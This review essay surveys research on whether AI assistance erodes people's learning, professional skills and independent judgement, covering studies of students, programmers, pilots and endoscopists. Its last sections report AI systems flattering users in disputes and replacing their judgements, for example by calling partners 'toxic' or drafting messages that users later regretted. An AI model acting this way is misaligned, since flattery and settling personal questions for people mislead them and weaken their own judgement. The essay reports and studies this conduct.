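They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, some people solved 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar and others solved them alone. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. People could skip any problem. The second experiment repeated this with a short test beforehand, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

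| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could solve 3 by asking the AI, so more of them stayed in the AI group than in the other group. The second experiment instead excluded people based on the test they took beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

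The people without AI probably did better partly because they had just practised on a dozen problems and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. The people with AI are unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. Those without it also seem to have been more willing to try. In both fraction experiments, skipped problems made up about half of the gap and wrong answers the other half. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. But they paid everyone the same amount however many problems they solved, so people lost no money by skipping. A student sitting an exam has more reason to persist. The researchers also tested people immediately, and acknowledge that the effect might disappear within hours.

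In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they went on to solve 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, almost exactly as many as people who never had AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because people chose how to use the assistant. Those who chose not to use it solved 89 percent, far more than the group that never had it. Neither group had any help, so the people who ignored the assistant must have been better at fractions or more determined to begin with, and the people who asked for hints may have been too.

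### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Adults also learn new skills at work, often with a deadline. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who had to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that handle several tasks at once. All knew the programming language Python, but none had used Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant for help as they built two features. Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, identifies the assistant as GPT-4o.

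According to Anthropic, the engineers who'd had AI averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67 percent. Those with AI finished the coding in about 23 minutes instead of 25, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Engineers who let AI write their programs need that ability most, because they have to notice its mistakes.

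Engineers in the AI group who learned more tended to ask why the code worked, or to ask about concepts and write the code themselves. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to a style of use, and a curious engineer may ask more questions and would probably learn more with any tool. Dividing 26 people by style also leaves very few in each group.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) comes closer to testing whether the amount of help matters, because it varied the price of help at random. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available to some of them, then alone again. Those who could get help cheaply asked for more of it. Their score rose by 1.32 between the first and last rounds, compared with 1.66 for people who paid more for help and 1.95 for people who had none. This is the order we would expect if help displaced practice, but the evidence is weak, because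 even the largest difference, between cheap help and no help, met only a lenient statistical standard.

### Chatbots and search engines

People often use AI to look things up where they would once have used a search engine. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, compares the two in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People read about a topic using either a chatbot's summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who used the chatbot felt they had learned less deeply and wrote less informative advice. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, in Science News Explores, explains that both groups saw identical facts in some of the experiments, so the chatbot users hadn't simply found worse information. Melumad and Yun think people learn more when they have to find and combine sources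 themselves.

In one experiment, 1,501 readers who didn't know where the advice came from found chatbot users' advice less helpful and trustworthy than web searchers' advice, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). But advice is an indirect measure of knowledge, since someone may know a lot about growing vegetables and still write brief, dull advice about it. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so people who cared about the result might have used the chatbot differently.

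### Brain activity and essays

The most widely discussed study in this field is also one of the least conclusive. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, in several sessions over four months. *PAUSE* (2026), which describes a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, reports that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

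The study used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures small changes in voltage through electrodes on the scalp. Connectivity is a statistical measure of how closely the signals from different places vary together. It can show that people's brains work differently when they write with ChatGPT, which is to be expected, since someone who is pasting in a paragraph isn't searching for words or planning the next sentence. EEG can't show that ChatGPT damaged anyone's brain, or that a person with weaker connectivity learned less. A fluent writer may need less mental effort than a struggling one.

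The last session bears more directly on learning, because people who had been using ChatGPT then wrote without it. They remained less engaged than the people who had been writing unaided. But only 18 people took part in that session, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes, and they were divided between two groups, so one or two unusual people could have changed the result. The former ChatGPT users had also had less practice at writing unaided, and might have caught up after a few more essays. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on* for a more conservative interpretation of the study's results.

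### When people learn more with AI

Some experiments have found the opposite. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira (2025) asked 150 people to predict whether people would learn more by practising with an AI writing tool than by practising alone. Nearly two thirds expected people to learn less with the tool. In the experiment, 2,238 people had a short lesson on clear writing and were then assigned to practise with the tool, practise alone or not practise. The task was to improve a badly written cover letter. The tool rewrote the letter instantly, following the principles in the lesson.

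Everyone then rewrote a new letter without AI. People who had practised with the tool did better than those who had practised alone by 0.38 standard deviations, which means the average person in the AI group did better than about 65 percent of the other group. The advantage was just as large the next day, when 87 percent came back for another test. Yet the AI group had made only about a quarter as many keystrokes during practice.

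GPT-4o graded the letters, and it may favour the kind of writing that AI tools produce. Its grades agreed fairly well with those of human raters, but human readers saw a smaller difference. When they compared pairs of letters and chose the writer more likely to get an interview, they picked 54 percent of the letters from people who had practised with AI and 50 percent of those from people who had practised alone.

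Practising alone taught people almost nothing. A day later, those who had spent four minutes rewriting without feedback wrote no better than people who hadn't practised at all, so the AI had little learning to displace. In a later experiment, Lira compared the tool with comments from 49 professional editors who had an average of 25 years' experience. People who practised with the tool scored slightly higher than those who got the editors' comments, though human readers rated the two groups' letters equally. In another experiment, people who were only shown an AI-written letter improved as much as people who practised with the tool. They seem to have learned from a good example.

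Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, also found a benefit. Undergraduates had a limited time to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, either without AI or with any AI tools they liked. Those with AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards and kept a smaller advantage a week later. They spent less of their time writing and more reading and looking things up, and said they enjoyed learning more. The benefit lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them, although here too students chose their own approach.

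Purpose-built tutors have also done well. Kestin and colleagues taught undergraduates physics both with a carefully designed AI tutor and in classes where students worked actively on problems, in random order. According to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, students learned more with the AI tutor than in the classes, at least when tested immediately. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a randomized trial in UK classrooms, LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching, was as good as human tutors working alone at helping students correct their maths mistakes. This is a demanding comparison because most students have no private tutor. But the trial measured only immediate progress, and students didn't get the same kind of help throughout, so it can't show what a year with LearnLM would do.

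Even a general chatbot can write useful teaching material. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised maths with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17 percent with ChatGPT's help and by 1.85 percent with no help. The difference in gains between ChatGPT's help and the tutors' help could have been due to chance.

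### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement can be explained by whether AI did the work that was later tested. The Turkish students had to solve equations in the exam, and the plain chatbot had solved equations for them during practice. Contractor and Reyes tested students' knowledge of a topic, and AI had done some of the writing, which left the students more time to read about the topic. If they had tested essay writing instead, the students who let AI write might have done worse.

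Lira's results fit this explanation less well, because the tool did exactly what people would later have to do themselves. But a reader can see the technique in a good cover letter, which is short, has clear headings and puts the request first. The answer to a fraction problem is just a number, and although a chatbot can show its working, someone who only wants the number has no reason to read it. Most of Lira's participants spent more than three minutes on the task, and 95 percent edited the AI's version, so they at least looked at it.

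The timing of help probably matters too. A student who has already tried a problem knows where she got stuck and can use a hint to fix that difficulty. In the Chicago and Toronto study that Pillay described, people with enough time did better if they thought before turning to AI. The tutor in the Turkish experiment asked for students' own work before helping, but that experiment can't isolate the effect of timing because the tutor also withheld answers and made fewer mistakes.

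Some results look favourable because people were tested while they still had the AI. The chatbot in the Turkish experiment would have looked like an excellent teacher if the experiment had ended after the practice stage. Comparing AI with a weak alternative also makes it look better. AI did well compared with four minutes of unguided rewriting, but it might do worse compared with a term of lessons from a good writing teacher.

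It is less clear whether newer models would change these results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between studies using ChatGPT-3.5 and those using ChatGPT-4, or between shorter and longer periods of use. That doesn't prove there is no difference, and these models are now old. But Liu and colleagues found harm with an assistant that already had every correct answer, so greater accuracy alone probably won't remove the harm. It may even make copying more attractive.

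### Learning outside experiments

The best evidence on longer periods comes from ALEKS, an online maths platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions with it from a ten-year period. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily do for them. They also did worse on such problems in later supervised tests, according to *PAUSE*. The students were doing real coursework, and supervision made it hard to use AI in the tests. But the platform's records don't show who used AI, so other changes in how students worked could explain part of the decline. FutureEd notes that the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. Four of its authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform.

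AI companies have far more data on how people use their products, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these data don't show what users learn. An assistant's records might show that a student's essays have improved since September, but not whether she could now write one alone.

How much learning students lose overall depends heavily on how they normally use AI. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science, technology, engineering and maths, in which 54 percent said they used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 percent said they used it as a shortcut to answers. Some of the 54 percent may misjudge how they use it, since the Turkish students who copied from the chatbot didn't think they had learned any less.

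## Whether trained professionals lose skill when AI assists them

The Turkish students had not yet learned the maths that the chatbot did for them. Pilots, doctors and accountants usually learn their work before a machine helps them with it, so they have skills to lose. Researchers have studied skill loss in pilots for decades but have only recently begun to study it in doctors who use AI.

### Bainbridge's ironies

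The classic argument for expecting professionals to lose skill is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automating an industrial process can add to its operators' problems instead of removing them. In a chemical plant that mostly runs itself, the operator watches the controls and takes over when something goes wrong. Because the machine handles everything routine, the problems left for him are rare and hard, and he lacks the everyday practice that would have prepared him for them. Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

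A more reliable machine can make the loss of skill worse, since the operator takes over less often. But the loss matters only where somebody has to take over. Few people today could operate an old-fashioned lift by hand, and they don't need to, because a stuck lift can wait for an engineer. Pilots whose instruments fail in flight have to take over immediately.

### Which flying skills last

In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots until they could fly well on instruments, stopped them flying for four months, then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of which steps came next, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was wrong.

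Airline pilots fly often, but computers do much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different systems turned off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience. Only two said they ever practised without the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to steer, yet most still flew well by hand. As they approached the airport area, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 15 percent of the time by hand and 8 percent on autopilot, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

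The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the computer that tracks the aircraft along its route. All had once learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune in a beacon and fly to it, but many then lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three went below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot made no significant error.

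Casner and colleagues also disabled the automatic warnings and introduced faults in the instruments. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 came close to stalling. Fourteen correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added thrust.

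Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, and the study had no comparison group who flew without it, so some of them might always have made these mistakes. A fault that affects every airspeed indicator would also confuse many well-practised pilots. The case for skill decay is stronger because the same kinds of skill faded in the 1971 study, where researchers knew the pilots had been proficient four months earlier.

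Casner and colleagues also asked pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Following what the computer is doing may therefore help pilots keep their navigation skills. But easily distracted people might navigate badly anyway, and 16 pilots are too few to measure the relationship precisely.

Office workers can lose skills too. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team studied accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This differs from the case of the engineers who learned the Trio library with AI, since they had no earlier skill with the library to lose.

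### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the percentage of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before and after it arrived. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre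 after the AI arrived, while the doctors got used to it.

| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate. The margin of error runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

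Changes in the patients are harder to rule out. Patients examined without AI after the centres introduced it were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference to the result. But the researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Those people may have been less likely to have adenomas.

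Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies also nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill within three months.

The results from days with AI fit this objection. In a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. Yet when using AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. Detection was therefore lower than before both with and without AI, as it would be if the doctors were more tired or the patients healthier.

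Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that using AI weakened the doctors' own detection skills, and that AI made up only part of the loss on days when they used it. If so, the trials may overstate AI's benefit, because the doctors who worked without it had often been using it on other days. Both explanations fit the three detection rates. Data from centres that didn't install AI could have helped distinguish between the explanations, because a fall in detection there over the same months would have pointed to a cause other than AI.

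Rates fell furthest at the centres where they had started highest. At one centre, the rate fell by 12.1 percentage points from 39.7 percent. A centre that does unusually well by chance in one quarter will probably be closer to average in the next, with or without AI, so chance may explain some of the fall.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have been searching less hard rather than losing their ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which people reading mammograms found less when they expected a computer to help. A doctor used to seeing AI draw a box round each growth may look less carefully when working without it.

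This would be just as bad for a patient whose adenoma she missed, but it might be easier to correct. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors might use the attention they save to expose more of the bowel wall or decide which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when AI is unavailable or wrong. The Polish figures slightly support their view. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths. But advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to show this reliably.

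In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to provide definitive conclusions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that clinicians had lost skills by using AI.

### Newer results from Norway and Japan

A later study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also took part in the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

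| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but the researchers found almost no lasting effect after adjusting for the change in patients. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that beginners who trained with AI later did better by several measures.

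Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may disappear once the AI is gone. Also, the experienced Norwegians didn't benefit from AI, and if they paid little attention to it, they had little reason to stop searching for themselves.

The margin of error in the result for experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, almost as large as the fall in Poland. The Norwegian study is therefore good evidence against a very large lasting loss of skill, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

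Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, doctors' detection rates without AI didn't decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Like the Polish doctors, they used AI for some patients and not others, so alternating doesn't seem to be harmful everywhere. But the doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the result but notes that the study covered only one centre and that the team included developers of the AI.

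Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out a more worrying result in the Japanese data, which is that doctors found invasive cancer in 31 patients when they worked without AI and in only 16 of an equally large group when they used it. Henry and East suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, so doctors would hardly need AI to see them. The team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the study didn't measure.

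### When patients would be worse off overall

If AI did cause the fall in Poland, patients examined without AI would be worse off, though those examined with it might benefit. The overall effect on patients would depend on how often doctors work without it.

Let b be the detection rate before AI, a the rate with AI, and u the unaided rate after doctors have used AI. If doctors work without AI in a share s of colonoscopies, the overall rate is s × u + (1 − s) × a. When a is higher than u, this is below b whenever

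s > (a − b) / (a − u).

Budzyń and colleagues supply b (28.4 percent) and u (22.4 percent). The answer depends heavily on a:

| Rate with AI | Where it comes from | Patients are worse off overall if the unaided share is |
|---|---|---|
| 25.3% | Measured by Budzyń and colleagues | Any size, even zero |
| 30.5% | The trials' 8.1 points added to 22.4% | More than 26% |
| 36.5% | The trials' 8.1 points added to 28.4% | More than 57% |

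If AI raised detection to 36.5 percent, patients would be better off overall as long as doctors did less than about 57 percent of colonoscopies without it ((36.5 − 28.4) / (36.5 − 22.4) = 8.1 / 14.1). Adding the 8.1 points to the lower rate of 22.4 percent, which gives 30.5 percent, makes sense if using AI had also weakened the doctors who worked without it in the trials, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without it. At that share, patients would be worse off overall if AI raised detection to 30.5 percent, but better off if it raised detection to 36.5 percent.

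These results are only an illustration. The calculation assumes that the unaided rate stays at 22.4 percent however often doctors work without AI, although a doctor who does so once a year would probably lose more skill than one who does so every other day. It also treats all adenomas as equally important. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that AI mainly helps doctors find tiny polyps, and that nobody has yet shown that finding them reduces deaths from bowel cancer.

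HMP Global Learning Network describes a study of how many patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy. The share was 0.21 percent before the AI era and 0.11 percent during it. Like the Polish study, this one compares two periods, so other improvements in care may explain part of the difference.

### Why a decline may go unnoticed

Macnamara and colleagues argue that a surgeon who uses an AI assistant may not notice that she is losing skill, as someone who gave up the piano for ten years would. She still operates every day and her operations still go well, but she no longer practises the decisions that the assistant makes for her. Macnamara and colleagues also expect AI to cause more skill loss than an autopilot, because AI takes over more of the thinking and mental skills fade faster than physical ones.

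A doctor would find it hard to spot such a decline in her own colonoscopy results. If her detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, she would find adenomas in six fewer patients out of every hundred, and wouldn't know which six. She would need roughly 800 colonoscopies before the change and 800 after it to have a good chance of detecting the fall, but the Polish doctors each did about 34 unaided colonoscopies after the AI was introduced.

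In a survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 77 percent of doctors and 70 percent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. But a doctor can fear losing skills without knowing whether she has lost any. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track results with and without AI separately, which would be more informative for a whole department than for one doctor.

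### Refresher practice

The usual remedy is to practise without automation. Macnamara and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration recommended regular manual flying after a rise in near misses and other signs that pilots' skills were declining. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off.

Evidence from pilots suggests that such practice should focus more on thinking than on handling the controls. Casner and colleagues recommend frequent practice at navigation and at diagnosing faults, and cite evidence that computer-based simulators may be enough. But the seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better with the faulty instruments than the other nine. The groups were small, and the pilots reported their own practice. Casner and colleagues suggest that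 airlines may rehearse the same few familiar failures, which wouldn't prepare pilots for an unfamiliar one.

The Polish study raises a similar doubt about switching the AI off. Its doctors already did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, and if AI did cause the fall, that practice didn't prevent it. This may be partly because doctors who miss an adenoma usually aren't told. Practice on recorded examinations might work better, because an instructor who knows what is there can show doctors what they missed. Mori told Scientific American that there is still no established way to prevent deskilling. Cash and colleagues list as open questions whether refresher training works and how often people would need it.

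## Whether people stop judging for themselves

People can stop using their judgement without losing it. A doctor who has kept all her skill, for example, can still miss a growth if she assumes the AI would have marked it.

Suppose Daniel and his sister have inherited their mother's house, which she wants to sell and he doesn't. He asks an AI assistant how much tax they would owe on a sale, and believes its answer even though a letter from the tax office gives a different figure. He asks whether they should sell, and adopts its recommendation before thinking it through himself. Then he asks whether it is selfish to refuse, and accepts its verdict. Daniel has accepted a wrong answer, failed to form his own view, and let the assistant decide what he values. Researchers have much better evidence about how people respond to wrong answers than about whether AI stops them forming views or changes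 their values.

### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, such as trusting the assistant's tax figure over the letter that contradicts it, from errors of omission. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the machine didn't report it, as when the doctor misses an unmarked growth.

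In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied how 1,372 people used a chatbot to solve puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Participants could ask the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, about any of seven puzzles. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

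In the first of three experiments, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 didn't. Those with the chatbot asked it about roughly half the puzzles. When they asked, they followed its correct answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time. In the third experiment, everyone had the chatbot for all but one puzzle. Some participants learned after each puzzle whether they were right, and earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery with each correct answer.

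| Share of puzzles solved | No chatbot | Chatbot had the right answer | Chatbot had the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The chatbot columns include puzzles that people solved without asking the chatbot. With pay and feedback, people rejected 42 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 20 percent without them. But the share of puzzles they solved was still 19 percentage points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they didn't have it. Because the same people got both pay and feedback, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

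The chatbot also made people more confident, and someone who feels sure has little reason to check. In the first experiment, people who had the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who didn't, although about half its answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. The 80 percent figure overstates how often this happened, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people often reach unaided, and people without the chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and only wanted to check would also count as surrendering.

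A better comparison is with people who had no chatbot. They were right 46 percent of the time, while people who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer were right at most 20 percent of the time. If the two groups were otherwise about equally good at the puzzles, wrong answers misled the people who got them about a quarter of the time, which is still a large effect. But each participant took part in only one session, so the experiments show that people accept bad advice but don't show that using AI makes them worse at judging advice.

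### Forming a view of one's own

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who use AI in office and professional work. The participants gave 936 examples of tasks they had used it for, and reported whether they had thought critically and how much effort this took. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Participants also said they spent more of their thinking on checking and combining the AI's output.

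These reports can't show that anyone's critical thinking has declined. Lee and colleagues asked how much effort people put into particular tasks, not what they were still able to do. A lawyer who has AI tidy up a table should report less effort, even though she has lost no ability. People may also misjudge their own thinking, as the Turkish students did when they didn't notice how little they had learned from the chatbot. And the survey has no record of how the workers thought before they used AI.

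Michael Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more often scored lower on critical thinking. His analysis suggested that cognitive offloading explained the link. Younger people relied on the tools more and had lower scores. But people who dislike hard thinking may be more likely to use AI, a weakness the survey shares with the studies of habitual GPS users.

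In the first of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking less used the chatbot more. Working on seven puzzles is unlikely to have changed how much they enjoyed it, so this difference between them probably existed before they used the chatbot.

Experiments have shown a narrower effect, that an assistant can influence what people say before they have worked out what they think. *Who's in Charge?* cites work by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model expressed different opinions in their texts. In the Chicago and Toronto study that Pillay described, people who used AI from the start tended to keep its first framing of the issue. If Daniel asks about the house before thinking it over, he may get sensible points about price, repairs and tax. He may then weigh them carefully without considering that he would like his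 children to know the garden he grew up in.

### Handing over value judgements

The largest study of how people hand over such judgements is *Who's in Charge?*, led by Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic. Sharma and his co-authors analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential". The term covers the effect of one conversation on one person, which is much narrower than the gradual disempowerment of whole societies.

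| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user says he trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of his life | 1 in 6,000 |

Anthropic reports that mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

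Claude rarely forced its views on anyone. Users asked whether they were in the wrong, or what to say to a girlfriend, and usually accepted the answer. In some conversations Claude called people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said they should leave. In others it wrote romantic messages word for word and told users to wait three or four hours before sending them. Some users later wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, and the study gives "it wasn't me" as an example of their wording.

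The researchers analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. People who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations highly, as we would expect if they didn't know the beliefs were false.

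Training on such ratings could make the problem worse, although the evidence for this is mixed. The researchers also used 360 invented prompts to test a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

The rates are rough because another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, classified the conversations. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This is a loose test, because rating a moderate case as severe counts as agreement. Small errors also matter more when something is rare. Out of every 100,000 conversations, the classifier found about 76 with severe potential to distort beliefs. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 50 of those 76 would be errors. In one clear mistake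 described in the study, the classifier was looking for users who treated Claude as an authority and also flagged users who had told Claude to call *them* "Master".

The count could also be too low, because a first filter discarded roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. The study shows that some people ask Claude to settle moral and personal questions for them, and gives a rough idea of how often. It can't show how many were worse off, because someone who sends a love letter Claude wrote may still mean what it says.

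### Flattering advice about quarrels

Experiments can test whether an assistant's verdict changes what people think of their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average. Because the researchers chose only such posts, any disagreement with readers would make the models look lenient, but half the time is still a high rate of disagreement.

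Cheng and colleagues then randomly assigned people to a flattering model or one that didn't flatter. In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute and an AI's reply, and answered as if they were the person who had asked. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model over eight rounds. On scales from 1 to 7, the flattering model had these effects compared with the other one:

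| | Imagined dispute | Participant's own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |

The flattering model's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's point of view, which may be why people became less willing to apologise. The effects were about as large after the researchers adjusted for participants' personalities and attitudes to AI, so they don't seem limited to especially gullible people.

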